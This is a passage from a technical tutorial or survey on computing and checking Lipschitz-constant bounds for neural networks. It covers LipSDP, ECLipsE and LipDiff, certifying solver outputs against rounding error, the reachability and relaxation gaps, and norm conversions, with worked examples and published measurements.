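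Whether LipDiff works depends on its starting point. It starts from multipliers that reproduce the naive product bound. From a random start, its bound for the convolutional MNIST network ended at 2,202, about 90 times the naive bound. Wang and colleagues say that their estimate is always at least as good as the naive bound, but this holds only if the run starts from the multipliers that reproduce that bound, computes the eigenvalues accurately and keeps its best value.

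Xu and Sivaranjani got much worse results from LipDiff on random deep networks with 80 neurons per layer. Its bound was 1.7 times the naive bound at 20 layers and 156 times at 30. One likely reason is the penalty constant, which sums products of squared norms over all neurons and can be huge in a deep network. When it is, a tiny positive eigenvalue adds a great deal to the bound.

### Which method suits which network

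| Network | Method | Expected bound |
|---|---|---|
| Up to one or two thousand hidden neurons in total | LipSDP-Neuron, with W₀ replaced by its square factor | The reference for the others |
| Deep, with layers of up to 50 neurons | Chordal-LipSDP with diagonal T | Same as LipSDP-Neuron |
| Deep, with layers of up to 200 neurons | ECLipsE or ECLipsE-Gen | About 1 per cent higher on random networks |
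| Layers of several hundred neurons or more | ECLipsE-Fast, after rescaling the neurons | Close to LipSDP-Layer |
| Convolutional, with a GPU available | LipDiff, started from the naive product | Between LipSDP-Neuron and the naive product |

The widths in the table come from the published tests and will vary with hardware and software. Kuang and colleagues needed 4 minutes and 46 seconds to run ECLipsE on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, although the 2024 laptop runs took under 8 seconds for random networks of that width with five layers. Kuang and colleagues expected LipSDP to take several times longer than ECLipsE. Rescaling the neurons took them only 31 seconds and closed just over half of the gap between the naive product and ECLipsE's bound, so it is worth trying first on a network of this kind.

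Every method here returns an upper bound on the same constant, so a user can start with the one that needs the least computation and stop once a bound is small enough for the guarantee. If none is small enough, the user can keep the smallest.

When the network is a controller in a feedback loop, even a tight Lipschitz bound may be too coarse, since a single number discards how the network interacts with the machine it controls. Wang and colleagues (2026) combine a fast Lipschitz method with a matrix inequality for the loop. The size of that inequality depends on the network's last two layers but not on its depth, so the user keeps part of the interaction without having to solve one inequality over all the neurons.

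## Checking that a returned number is a certificate

√ρ is a proven Lipschitz bound only if M(ρ, T) has no positive eigenvalue, and a solver ensures this only up to a small tolerance. The returned number can therefore be slightly below the true Lipschitz constant, or far below it if something else went wrong. A short calculation with the solver's multipliers gives a bound that doesn't depend on the solver's accuracy, and a few simple tests catch most other mistakes.

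### Why the solver's answer is not yet a proof

At the optimum, the largest eigenvalue of M is zero, because otherwise the solver could lower ρ. The solution is therefore on the boundary of the feasible set, and a rounding error can push it outside. According to *Conic optimization for extremal geometry* (2025), interior-point solvers usually return matrices that should be positive semidefinite but have slightly negative eigenvalues, and that also violate the linear constraints. *In SDP relaxations, inaccurate solvers do robust optimization* (2018) models such a solver as replacing the condition X ⪰ 0 with X ⪰ −ηI for a small η. In LipSDP, the condition M ⪯ 0 then becomes M ⪯ ηI.

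Solver tolerance has a large effect on the bound when the weights are small. The network f(x) = 0.01 · ReLU(0.01x) has Lipschitz constant 0.0001. With ρ = 0 and a multiplier of 0.0001, the largest eigenvalue of M is just under 10⁻⁸. A solver with an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁸ can accept this point and return a bound of 0.

Formally verifying the solver would not solve this problem. *Formally Verified Semidefinite Programming* (Hart, 2026) presents what appears to be the first verified solver for semidefinite programs, but its proof treats floating-point operations as exact and guarantees only that the solver's answer approximately satisfies the optimality conditions.

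### Recomputing ρ from the multipliers

A bound needs a feasible point but not an optimal one, so we can keep the solver's diagonal T, discard its ρ and calculate the smallest ρ that this T allows. For slopes in [0, 1], the Schur complement eliminates one hidden layer after another, starting at the output:

Xₗ = 2Tₗ − WₗᵀWₗ,

Xₖ = 2Tₖ − WₖᵀTₖ₊₁Xₖ₊₁⁻¹Tₖ₊₁Wₖ for k = l − 1, …, 1,

ρ = the largest eigenvalue of W₀ᵀT₁X₁⁻¹T₁W₀.

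Every Xₖ must be positive definite. If so, the new ρ is the smallest value for which M(ρ, T) ⪯ 0. Every multiplier is then positive too, because Xₖ is 2Tₖ minus a positive semidefinite matrix. ECLipsE eliminates layers from the input side, but starting at the output is more convenient here because ρ appears only in the input block and isn't needed until the last step.

For the example network f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x − 1), the optimum is T = diag(1, 2) with ρ = 4. Suppose a solver stops at T = diag(1.01, 1.98) and ρ = 3.9996. This error is much larger than usual, to make the digits visible. The resulting bound, √3.9996 ≈ 1.9999, is false, and M has an eigenvalue of about 0.00016. The recomputation takes three steps.

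1. X₁ = 2T − W₁ᵀW₁ = (1.02 1; 1 2.96). Its diagonal entries and its determinant, 2.0192, are positive, so it is positive definite.
2. T₁W₀ = (2.02, 1.98).
3. ρ = (2.96 · 2.02² − 2 · 2.02 · 1.98 + 1.02 · 1.98²) / 2.0192 = 8.077592 / 2.0192 ≈ 4.0004.

The new bound is 2.0001. Errors of 1 per cent in the multipliers raised the bound by only 0.005 per cent, because ρ changes very little with T near its minimum.

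The calculation takes on the order of w³ operations for each layer of w neurons and never forms all of M. It works for multipliers from any source, including ECLipsE and LipDiff. Wang and colleagues' 2026 paper divides the multipliers by ρ, so its multipliers must first be multiplied by ρ. An inaccurate ρ cannot make the bound invalid, since any T that passes the test gives a valid bound.

An Xₖ can fail to be positive definite even if the solver's answer is nearly right. In the ten-neuron ReLU network with weights 1 and ±1, the best multiplier is 5 for every neuron, and X₁ = 10I − W₁ᵀW₁ then has an eigenvalue of zero. If the solver returns 4.9999 instead, that eigenvalue is −0.0002. One can fix this by scaling the multipliers of hidden layer k by c^(l+1−k), where c is slightly above 1. If all the multipliers are positive, a large enough c always works. When the original T passes the check,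 the scaling raises ρ by a factor of at most cˡ. In the ten-neuron network, c = 1.0001 gives a multiplier of 5.0004 and a bound of 5.0002.

For a general slope interval, the elimination becomes

Xₖ = 2Tₖ + 2αβWₖᵀTₖ₊₁Wₖ − (α + β)²WₖᵀTₖ₊₁Xₖ₊₁⁻¹Tₖ₊₁Wₖ,

and ρ is the largest eigenvalue of (α + β)²W₀ᵀT₁X₁⁻¹T₁W₀ − 2αβW₀ᵀT₁W₀. If α is positive, we must check separately that the multipliers are nonnegative.

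Another repair keeps the solver's ρ and adds c times the largest eigenvalue of M, as LipDiff's objective does. A large enough constant is c = 1 + ‖W₀‖² + ‖W₀‖²‖W₁‖² + …, with one term for the input and one for each hidden layer. In the example this gives 3.9996 + 6 · 0.00017 ≈ 4.0006. The correction also works when M includes valid constraints between neurons, even if these add blocks that the elimination doesn't handle. However, it is too coarse for deep networks with a large c.

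### Removing the remaining rounding error

The elimination itself runs in floating-point arithmetic, so it can introduce rounding errors. Multiplying the final bound by a factor such as 1.000001 is a reasonable precaution for an engineering estimate, but a proof has to account for those errors.

One way to check the inequality is a Cholesky factorisation, which writes a positive definite matrix as a triangular matrix times its transpose and breaks down if the matrix isn't positive definite. *Nonlinear Craig Interpolant Generation* (2019) gives a safety margin for rounding error. If the floating-point factorisation succeeds on a matrix C with D rows, then C + 2βI is positive semidefinite. In double precision, β is approximately (D + 1) · 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ times the sum of C's diagonal entries. For 984 rows and a diagonal sum of 10,000, 2β is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. We subtract slightly more than 2β from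 each diagonal entry of −M and factorise the result.

This accounts for rounding in the factorisation but not in the entries of M. Interval arithmetic accounts for both by replacing each number with an interval that must contain it. *Abstract Interpretation with Higher-Dimensional Ellipsoids and Conic Extrapolation* (2015) applies it to a variant of the Cholesky factorisation and notes that the method can only confirm that a matrix is positive definite if it is so by some margin. The optimal M has no margin, so a user has to create one by slightly increasing ρ and the multipliers.

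The check can also be done in exact arithmetic, since floating-point weights are fractions whose denominators are powers of two. *A computer-assisted proof of one-cell snaking and lattice trapping* (2026) uses floating-point Cholesky only to propose a triangular integer matrix B. It then checks in exact integer arithmetic that each diagonal entry of BABᵀ exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, which proves that A is positive definite. A badly chosen B makes the check fail but can't produce a false proof. For the small example, exact decimal arithmetic is enough. Since 4.0004 · 2.0192 = 8.07760768 is greater than 8.077592, ρ = 4.0004 is feasible. Since 2.0001² = 4.00040001 is greater than 4.0004, the Lipschitz constant is at most 2.0001.

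Whichever arithmetic we use, we have to approximate the last eigenvalue from above. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, warn that power iteration, a common way to compute spectral norms, doesn't guarantee an upper bound. They use Gram iteration, which gives an upper bound at every step. It starts from the square root of the sum of squared entries. For the matrix W = (1 1; 0 1), whose spectral norm is 1.61803, this gives √3 ≈ 1.732. Applying the same formula to WᵀW and taking a square root gives 1.627, and one more round gives 1.6182.

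General tools exist for other semidefinite programs. *Rigorous Error Bounds for the Optimal Value in Semidefinite Programming*, by Jansson, Chaykin and Keil, shows how to compute rigorous bounds from a solver's approximate output, often with little extra computation. VSDP, a MATLAB and Octave package, does this and accounts for all rounding errors, according to its *Getting started* documentation. But *Bounding averages rigorously using semidefinite programming* (2016) reports that VSDP may return a very loose or infinite bound for large problems. There seems to be no published use of VSDP on LipSDP, where recomputing ρ from T serves the same purpose with less work.

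Rounding also occurs when the network runs. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, notes that a network in floating-point arithmetic has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close the two inputs are. For three ordinary image classifiers, a search at the usual perturbation sizes found no certified test image that rounding made vulnerable. Murray then added a bias of 10⁶ to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and a compensating bias at the output. The test accuracy barely changed, but for 24 of the 9,549 images certified at a distance of 0.3, the search found a nearby image that the network classified differently. LipSDP's bound does not depend on biases, so it would not change. Murray keeps the exact-arithmetic Lipschitz constant and adds a separate bound on the rounding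 error in the outputs. The added bound lowered the share of certified images from 95.74 to 95.50 per cent on MNIST and from 46.12 to 18.90 per cent on CIFAR-10.

### Tests that expose a wrong number

The recomputation is only as good as the weights and the slope interval it starts from. Three comparisons can expose mistakes in these inputs.

**Gradients.** A valid bound is at least the norm of the Jacobian at every input. It is best to compute the Jacobian from the network in use rather than the exported weights, and to search for inputs where this norm is large by gradient ascent rather than random sampling.

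If the activation slopes lie in [0, 1], a correct LipSDP solution cannot give a bound below the norm of the weight product, ‖Wₗ ⋯ W₀‖. A smaller number therefore indicates an error in setting up or solving the program. It does not prove that the number is below the network's Lipschitz constant, which can itself be smaller than that norm.

For slopes in [0, 1], the optimum cannot exceed the naive product bound ‖Wₗ‖ ⋯ ‖W₀‖. For sigmoid networks, this bound should include a factor of 1/4 per hidden layer. A larger number may still be a valid bound, but it means that the solver stopped early or the input was wrong.

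| Mistake | Gradients | Weight product | Naive bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU treated as having slopes in [0, 1] | Exposed if the search finds a steep enough input | Missed | Missed |
| Sigmoid treated as having slopes in [0, 1] | Missed | Missed | Often exposed |
| A square weight matrix transposed | Often exposed | Often exposed if the product uses the correct matrix | Missed |
| T with couplings between neurons | Sometimes exposed | Missed | Missed |
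| Failed solve, number far too small | Exposed | Often exposed | Missed |
| ρ reported in place of √ρ, with ρ > 1 | Missed | Missed | Sometimes exposed |

A transposed weight matrix is easy to overlook because some software stores weights with one row per input instead of one row per neuron. If the matrix isn't square, the dimensions usually clash and the program stops, but a square matrix causes no such error. Suppose W₀ = (0 2; 1 0) and W₁ = (2 0; 0 1), with ReLU between them. The true constant is 4, but LipSDP returns 2 if the user transposes W₀. The naive bound is 4 either way. We can detect the error because 2 is less than ‖W₁W₀‖ = 4, but only if we don't compute the product from the same transposed matrix.

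A stronger version of the weight-product test also detects couplings. We place diagonal matrices of zeros and ones, in any pattern, between the weight matrices and take the norm of the product. With diagonal T, each neuron's term in M vanishes when its slope is 0 or 1, so LipSDP's number cannot be below any of these norms. For the example network, switching off the second neuron gives a norm of 2, whereas LipSDP-Network returns 1. A number that fails this test may still be a true bound for particular biases, but it didn't come from a correct diagonal program.

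Another useful test is to halve one layer's weights and double the next layer's. LipSDP-Neuron must return the same bound afterward. Tobler and colleagues used this kind of rescaling to expose a bug in an earlier robustness certifier, which multiplies the norms of the layers. After many rounds of rescaling, the certifier computed Lipschitz constants that were far too small. The team found adversarial examples for 8,682 MNIST test images that it had declared robust, and each one disproves the claimed constant.

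None of these tests can detect a violation within the solver's tolerance. That requires recomputing ρ.

### Checklist for someone else's bound

1. Find out exactly what the bound covers: which norm, all inputs or only a ball, and whether the function includes preprocessing. If preprocessing divides the inputs by 0.3, the constant for the raw inputs is 1/0.3 times larger.
2. Look up the activation in the network and confirm that [α, β] contains all of its slopes.
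3. Ask which variant produced the number, and reject any T with nonzero entries off the diagonal unless the extra constraints come with a proof.
4. Ask for the weights and T, and recompute ρ. The example runs on Fazlyab and colleagues' code page print only the final number, so the person who ran the code may need to save T separately.
5. If T is not available, compute a bound independently. Any sound bound at or below the claimed number proves the claim, and sometimes the naive product bound is enough.
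6. Search for steep inputs on the network in use, and compare the number with the weight-product norms and the naive bound.
7. If the network was split into pieces, repeat these checks for each piece and multiply the bounds.
8. Check that the last digit was rounded up. The code page prints 36.482 for its sample network, where the LipSDP-Neuron bound is exact, so if the software rounded down, the printed value is slightly too small.
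9. If a safety guarantee depends on the bound, ask how it accounts for rounding when the network runs.

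## How close the bound comes to the true constant

A LipSDP bound can exceed the true Lipschitz constant because the method allows combinations of activation slopes that the network cannot produce, and because it describes the set of allowed combinations only approximately. The formal Lipschitz constant includes only the first of these errors, so it separates the two.

### The formal Lipschitz constant

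For a network with weight matrices W₀, …, Wₗ and slopes in [α, β], the formal Lipschitz constant is

F = max ‖WₗDₗWₗ₋₁ ⋯ D₁W₀‖,

where each Dₖ ranges over all diagonal matrices with entries in [α, β]. The norm is a convex function of each single entry, so the maximum occurs with every entry equal to α or β. For a ReLU network, F is the largest norm over all on/off patterns of the hidden neurons, including patterns that no input produces.

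If L is the true constant and √ρ the LipSDP-Neuron bound, then

L ≤ F ≤ √ρ.

The first inequality holds because the Jacobian at almost every input has the form WₗDₗ ⋯ D₁W₀ for some permitted slopes. For the second, given any permitted D₁, …, Dₗ, the layer changes δₖ = DₖWₖ₋₁δₖ₋₁ satisfy every neuron's inequality. M ⪯ 0 then implies that the output change has norm at most √ρ‖δ₀‖.

The distance from L to F is the reachability gap, and the distance from F to √ρ is the relaxation gap. For the example network ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x − 1), L, F and √ρ are all 2. If the second neuron is ReLU(x + 1) instead, L falls to 1 while F and √ρ stay at 2, so the error comes entirely from the reachability gap.

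### The reachability gap

The size of this gap depends on the biases, as a pair of tanh neurons shows. The network

f(x) = tanh(x) − tanh(x + t)

has the same weights for every t, and LipSDP-Neuron returns F = 1 for all of them. The true constant is 0 for t = 0, about 0.077 for t = 0.1 and about 0.66 for t = 1, and it approaches 1 as t grows. The two neurons cancel when their steep parts coincide, and they stop cancelling when the bias moves those parts away from each other. Kuang and colleagues build wide networks from this pair, for which the loss per layer can grow in proportion to the width.

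Losses of this kind multiply with depth. If we apply the network with t = 1 ten times in a row, the true constant is at most 0.66¹⁰ ≈ 0.016, but LipSDP still returns 1, which is more than 60 times the true constant.

A network without biases can have the gap too. Kuang and colleagues give the example y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y). Since y is never negative, z is always 0, but F and the LipSDP bound are both 1,000,000. Another example is MaxMin, which sorts two numbers and has Lipschitz constant 1. One can write it as a linear map plus two ReLU neurons with inputs x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* shows that LipSDP then gives √2. The formal constant is also √2. Reaching that value requires the two neurons to be both active or both inactive, which cannot happen when x₁ and x₂ differ, because the neurons' inputs then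 have opposite signs.

The gap is zero in one common case: a network with a single hidden layer, no more neurons than inputs, and linearly independent rows in W₀. For any values we choose, some input x gives the neurons those values, so every combination of slopes occurs (or, for tanh, comes arbitrarily close to occurring), and L = F. A classifier for MNIST images has 784 inputs, and randomly initialised weights almost never have dependent rows, so this covers practically every one-hidden-layer MNIST network with up to 784 neurons. However, the steepest point may be far from any real image, and the constant over the set of images may be smaller.

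This reasoning doesn't extend to a second hidden layer of a ReLU network. The first layer's outputs are never negative, so a second-layer neuron with negative weights and a negative bias is never active.

### The relaxation gap

A LipSDP bound can exceed the formal constant F because the program combines all the neurons' inequalities into one weighted sum. For one hidden layer and one output, Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022) limited this excess in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*. They proved that a semidefinite program for F returns at most √(π/2) ≈ 1.253 times F, and that LipSDP-Neuron is the dual of such a program. Their argument assumes activation slopes in [0, 1] and starts from an optimization problem over signs.

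1. Let aᵢ be the vector of weights into neuron i, multiplied by the weight out of it. If the neurons have slopes dᵢ, the network's gradient is Σdᵢaᵢ, so F is the greatest length of this sum when every dᵢ is 0 or 1.
2. Write dᵢ = (1 + tᵢ)/2, where tᵢ is 1 or −1, and let a₀ be the sum of all the aᵢ. Then F = ½ max ‖a₀ + Σtᵢaᵢ‖. We can also give a₀ a sign t₀, because reversing all the signs at once leaves the length unchanged.
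3. Squaring gives F² = ¼ max Σᵢⱼ tᵢtⱼ aᵢᵀaⱼ. This is a matrix mixed-norm problem: it asks how long a vector a matrix can produce from an input whose entries are all between −1 and 1.
4. Replace each product tᵢtⱼ by an entry Xᵢⱼ of a positive semidefinite matrix X with ones on its diagonal. The signs themselves give one such matrix, so the new maximum cannot be smaller. The problem is now a semidefinite program.

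The factor √(π/2) comes from a result of Nesterov (1998). The usual proof uses the optimal X to generate random signs. If g₀, …, gₙ are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix X, and tᵢ is the sign of gᵢ, then the average of tᵢtⱼ is (2/π) arcsin Xᵢⱼ. The matrix with entries arcsin Xᵢⱼ − Xᵢⱼ is positive semidefinite, so the average of Σtᵢtⱼaᵢᵀaⱼ is at least 2/π times the relaxed maximum. Some choice of signs does at least as well as the average, so F² ≥ (2/π)ρ, or equivalently √ρ ≤ √(π/2) F.

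For a network with a single input, the aᵢ are numbers and the relaxation is exact, so both maxima equal ½(|Σaᵢ| + Σ|aᵢ|). This is the formula (A + B)/2 from the comparison of the two variants.

With many inputs, a network can come arbitrarily close to the factor 1.253. Take f(x) = Σ ReLU(vᵢᵀx), where the vᵢ are n vectors of length 1 spread evenly in all directions of an m-dimensional space. The neurons active at x are those whose vᵢ point to the same side as x. That is also the choice that makes the sum of the vᵢ longest, so L = F. The LipSDP-Neuron bound is n/(2√m), which leads to these ratios:

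| Directions of the vᵢ | √ρ divided by F |
|---|---|
| Three, in the plane | 1.06 |
| Very many, in the plane | 1.11 |
| Very many, in three dimensions | 1.15 |
| Very many, in ten dimensions | 1.22 |
| Limit as the dimension grows | 1.253 |

Another polynomial-time method is unlikely to have a better guarantee. Wang and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Briët, Regev and Saket that approximating the mixed norm within any smaller factor is NP-hard. The same hardness applies to networks, because two ReLU neurons per term can compute f(x) = Σ|aᵢᵀx|, whose formal constant is exactly such a norm. Adding valid constraints between neurons can still improve the bound on particular networks, as it did by 6 per cent in earlier examples.

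For deeper networks, the LipSDP bound can exceed the formal constant by more than a factor of 1.253. If one hidden layer passes a single number to the next, both the formal constant and the LipSDP bound of the whole network are products of the values for its two parts. With two layers built from the vectors above, the bound can therefore be close to π/2 ≈ 1.57 times the formal constant. Wang and colleagues leave open whether any guarantee independent of the network holds for the multi-layer version of their program, which uses the same neuron inequalities for another norm.

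### The 2019 comparison

Fazlyab and colleagues compared methods on networks with five hidden layers, which they trained on MNIST with the Adam optimiser to a test accuracy above 97 per cent. They plotted the bounds from LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer with those from two other methods:

- CPLip, by Combettes and Pesquet, treats the activations as averages of the identity and a map that never increases distances. Its cost grows exponentially with the number of layers.
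- SeqLip, by Scaman and Virmaux, decomposes each weight matrix into its singular vectors and then searches for the worst slopes between one pair of matrices at a time. The search is greedy, so the result can be too low.

LipSDP-Neuron gave the smallest bounds. This part of the result is reliable because those bounds are sound, so any larger number from another method is a worse bound.

Fazlyab and colleagues also claim that their bounds "almost coincide with the true Lipschitz constant". They compared the bounds with the naive lower bound ‖Wₗ ⋯ W₀‖ and did not compute the true constant, which the naive lower bound can exceed. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), LipSDP and the naive lower bound both give 2, but the true constant is 1.

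The comparison does tell us something about the formal constant. The norm of the product is the gain when all slopes are 1, so

‖Wₗ ⋯ W₀‖ ≤ F ≤ √ρ.

If the two outer numbers are nearly equal, the relaxation gap is small. The 2019 plot is therefore good evidence that LipSDP-Neuron came close to the formal constant on those networks, but it gives no information about the reachability gap. There is no general reason to expect that gap to be small with five hidden layers.

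For a ReLU network, the norm of Wₗ ⋯ W₀ is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant if some input strictly activates every neuron, because the Jacobian at that input is Wₗ ⋯ W₀. The network is linear where all neurons are active, so the inputs that activate them all satisfy a set of linear inequalities, and a linear program can check whether any input satisfies them strictly. Fazlyab and colleagues report no such test.

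### Finding a proper lower estimate

A lower bound on the true constant has to come from evaluating the actual network at particular inputs. It can be the ratio ‖f(x) − f(y)‖/‖x − y‖ for any two different inputs x and y, or the norm of the Jacobian at any input where the network is differentiable. If LipSDP returns 10 and the Jacobian has norm 9 at some input, LipSDP's bound is at most about 11 per cent too large, whichever gap is responsible.

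Luo and colleagues search for steep inputs by maximising the gradient norm with an optimiser and automatic differentiation. They assume the network is twice differentiable, which a ReLU network is not. The Jacobian of a ReLU network is constant on each linear piece, so the Jacobian's norm has zero derivative almost everywhere and gradient ascent has no direction to follow. One remedy is to search on a copy of the network with a smooth approximation of ReLU, then evaluate the original network at the points found.

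The inputs must also avoid the kinks. Software usually sets the slope of ReLU at 0 to 0, and the reported Jacobian can then be wrong. For example,

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(−x − 1)

is −1 for every x, but this convention gives it a slope of −1 at x = 0. In a ReLU network without biases, the all-zero input lies on the kink of every neuron.

### Measurements by width and depth

Wang and colleagues trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on MNIST for ten epochs and bounded the Lipschitz constant of the score for the digit 8 in the Euclidean norm. For networks with 8 and 16 neurons, they also computed the formal constant exactly by trying every on/off pattern. The sampled value is the largest gradient norm at 200,000 random inputs.

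| Hidden neurons | Naive product bound | LipSDP-Neuron | Formal constant | Largest sampled gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.035 | 6.531 | 6.527 | 6.527 |
| 16 | 13.936 | 8.801 | 8.799 | 8.795 |
| 64 | 22.501 | 12.573 | – | 11.901 |
| 128 | 30.972 | 15.205 | – | 13.030 |
| 256 | 35.716 | 18.590 | – | 14.610 |

The relaxation gap is below 0.1 per cent in both networks where we can measure it, far less than the 25 per cent the theorem allows. With so few neurons and 784 inputs, the reachability gap should be zero, so these bounds are almost exact.

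For the larger networks, the ratio of the bound to the sampled value grows from 1.06 to 1.27, at least partly because of the sampling. At 256 neurons, the guarantee implies that F is at least 18.590/1.2533 ≈ 14.83, which is above the largest sampled gradient. If the rows of W₀ are independent, some input has a gradient at least this large, and the 200,000 random inputs missed it. In that case the bound is at most 25 per cent above the true constant and may be much closer.

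The LipSDP-Neuron bound is 49 to 63 per cent of the naive product bound on these networks. At 128 neurons it is slightly below half, a ratio that LipSDP-Layer cannot reach with one hidden layer.

Depth affects how close the bound is much more than width does. Wang and colleagues measured this in the maximum norm, where the size of an input change is the largest change in any pixel. Their program uses the same inequality for each neuron as LipSDP-Neuron. Every hidden layer in the table has 64 neurons.

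| Hidden layers | Naive product bound | Semidefinite program | Largest sampled gradient | Program divided by sampled value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,208 | 287.6 | 253.9 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 9,024 | 529.4 | 311.9 | 1.70 |
| 6 | 14,230,000 | 5,156.5 | 1,168.8 | 4.4 |
| 7 | 82,370,000 | 8,327.2 | 1,130.6 | 7.4 |

At seven hidden layers, the program's bound is almost 10,000 times smaller than the naive bound but still 7.4 times the steepest gradient found. The measurements cannot show how much of the factor of 7.4 comes from each gap and how much from poor sampling. Random sampling covers fewer of the possible patterns in deeper networks, and the constructed examples show that both gaps can also grow with depth.

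More recent work mostly compares upper bounds with each other. The next table gives the best bound as a share of the naive product bound, calculated from results by Xu and Sivaranjani, by Wang, Hu and their co-authors, and by Kuang and colleagues.

| Network | Weights | Method | Share of naive bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 2024 | Trained on MNIST | LipSDP-Neuron | 52% |
| Two hidden layers of 100, 2026 | Trained on MNIST | ECLipsE | 67% |
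| Convolutional, 2024 | Trained on CIFAR10 | LipDiff | 42% |
| 10 layers of 100, 2024 | Random | LipSDP-Neuron | 82% |
| 20 layers of 100, 2024 | Random | LipSDP-Neuron | 80% |
| 100 layers of 100, 2024 | Random | ECLipsE | 61% |

These shares show how much each method lowers the bound, but not how far the bound still is above the true constant, because all but one of the results lack a lower estimate of that constant. The exception is the small ReLU network of Vahedi Noori and colleagues, where the error is 6 per cent.

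Results on random networks also depend heavily on how the weights are drawn. From the 2019 plot for a random 100-layer network with normally distributed weights, Kuang and colleagues read that the naive bound was more than 10²⁰ times larger than the better ones. A large square matrix of independent normal numbers with mean zero has a norm about twice the factor by which it stretches a typical vector, so the naive bound can overestimate by almost a factor of 2 at each layer. If all the weights are positive, the naive bound is close to exact. An improvement over the naive bound on random weights is therefore weak evidence of a similar improvement on a trained network.

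### Networks trained under the naive bound

How close the bound comes to the true constant depends as much on the kind of training as on the architecture. Kuang and colleagues argue that training can make the naive product bound tight. They accept the usual argument for LipSDP, that the naive bound is too loose to be useful, only for networks trained without regard to that bound. They add the bound, multiplied by a weight μ, to the training loss. Every 200 steps they multiply μ by the ratio of the current bound to the allowed one, so μ rises when the bound is above the allowed value and falls when it is below.

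Training with a penalty on the naive bound removes slack that a semidefinite program would otherwise eliminate. Rescaling a hidden neuron in a ReLU network changes the naive bound but not the function, so training that minimises loss plus penalty will move towards the scaling with the lowest naive bound. On the conventionally trained network, rescaling alone closed over half of the gap between the naive bound and ECLipsE's bound.

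The penalty also favours weight matrices whose stretched directions line up. For instance, a network without activations can compute x ↦ 3x with the matrices (3 0; 0 1) and (1 0; 0 3), which have a naive bound of 9, or with √3 times the identity twice, which has a naive bound of 3. For networks without activations that compute the identity map, Kuang and colleagues prove that the naive bound is exact precisely when it is as small as possible, and that every matrix then stretches all directions equally. Real networks have activations, so the theorem is only a simplified model of them. But LipSDP can never return less than ‖Wₗ ⋯ W₀‖, so it can barely improve on a naive bound that is already close to that norm.

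The experiment compares training losses on MNIST at ten limits on the Lipschitz bound, from 10 to 100. The Sandwich column is for a ReLU network built so that its weights always satisfy LipSDP's matrix inequality. The other two columns are for networks trained with a penalty on the naive bound, one with ReLU and one with an activation that replaces each value with its cosine and sine.

| Allowed bound | Sandwich | ReLU with penalty | Cosine and sine with penalty |
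|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.40 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.30 × 10⁻³ | 5.48 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 21.5 | 9.85 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 46.4 | 8.02 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.28 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.07 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 2.09 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.40 × 10⁻⁹ |

The two ReLU columns come closest to a direct comparison of the two kinds of bound. The semidefinite bound is better by a factor of 7.5 when the allowed bound is 10, but its advantage disappears by about 60. So for ReLU networks, the argument for the naive bound holds only when the constraint is fairly loose. Every method reached a test accuracy between 98.05 and 98.79 per cent at every allowed bound, so these differences had little practical effect on MNIST.

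Training cannot remove part of the gap between the bound and the true constant for ReLU networks, because the bound allows activation patterns that no input can produce. For example, any ReLU network with one hidden layer that computes x for all real numbers needs some neurons that are active on the far left and others that are active on the far right. The products of incoming and outgoing weights must add up to 1 in each group, so the product of the weight matrices is 2. The naive bound and the LipSDP bound are therefore both at least 2, although the function has Lipschitz constant 1.

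The activation in the last column, (cos x, sin x), avoids this because its derivative has length 1 everywhere, so it never shrinks a small change. It also makes biases unnecessary, because a sum such as w₁ sin(x + b₁) + w₂ sin(x + b₂) equals A cos x + B sin x for some A and B. If the two sines cancel, A and B are zero, so the cancellation is visible in the weights. With this activation, the penalised network had the lowest loss of the six methods in the study at seven of the ten allowed bounds.

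Kuang and colleagues give no LipSDP bounds for the networks they trained under the penalty, so nobody has directly measured how much a semidefinite program would tighten their bounds. A user can check this with little computation by comparing the naive bound with ‖Wₗ ⋯ W₀‖. If the two are within a few per cent of each other, LipSDP is not worth running.

### Converting a bound to the maximum norm

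Many robustness questions concern changes of at most ε in each pixel, meaning changes whose maximum norm is at most ε. LipSDP bounds the Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm. Since ‖x − y‖₂ ≤ √n ‖x − y‖∞ for inputs with n entries, a Euclidean bound L gives the bound √n · L when the input change is measured in the maximum norm. On MNIST, n = 784, so the bound grows by a factor of 28.

Fazlyab and colleagues give a general factor, n^(1/p − 1/q), for converting the Euclidean bound to one with the q-norm on inputs and the p-norm on outputs. Their derivation requires p ≤ 2 ≤ q, which they do not state. The formula can fail without this condition. With the maximum norm on both sides, it gives a factor of 1, but f(x) = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, which has Euclidean constant 1, increases by √2 when both inputs increase by 1. The formula also uses the same n for inputs and outputs. When the dimensions differ,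 the factor under the same condition is n_out^(1/p − 1/2) · n_in^(1/2 − 1/q).

For a network with one output, the exact Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm is the largest sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries at any point. Converting the Euclidean constant by multiplying it by √n, where n is the number of inputs, gives an upper bound on this constant. That sum of absolute values equals √n times the gradient's Euclidean length only if all the entries have the same absolute value. With 784 inputs, f(x) = x₁ has constant 1 in both norms, but the conversion gives 28. The sum of all inputs divided by 28 has Euclidean constant 1 and maximum-norm constant 28, so the conversion is exact.

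Trained networks fall in between. Wang and colleagues report bounds in both norms for one-hidden-layer MNIST networks of the same sizes. They used the same training procedure in both experiments but do not say whether the networks were the same, so the comparison below is only indicative. The converted column lists 28 times the LipSDP-Neuron bound. LiPopt is an earlier method based on polynomial optimisation.

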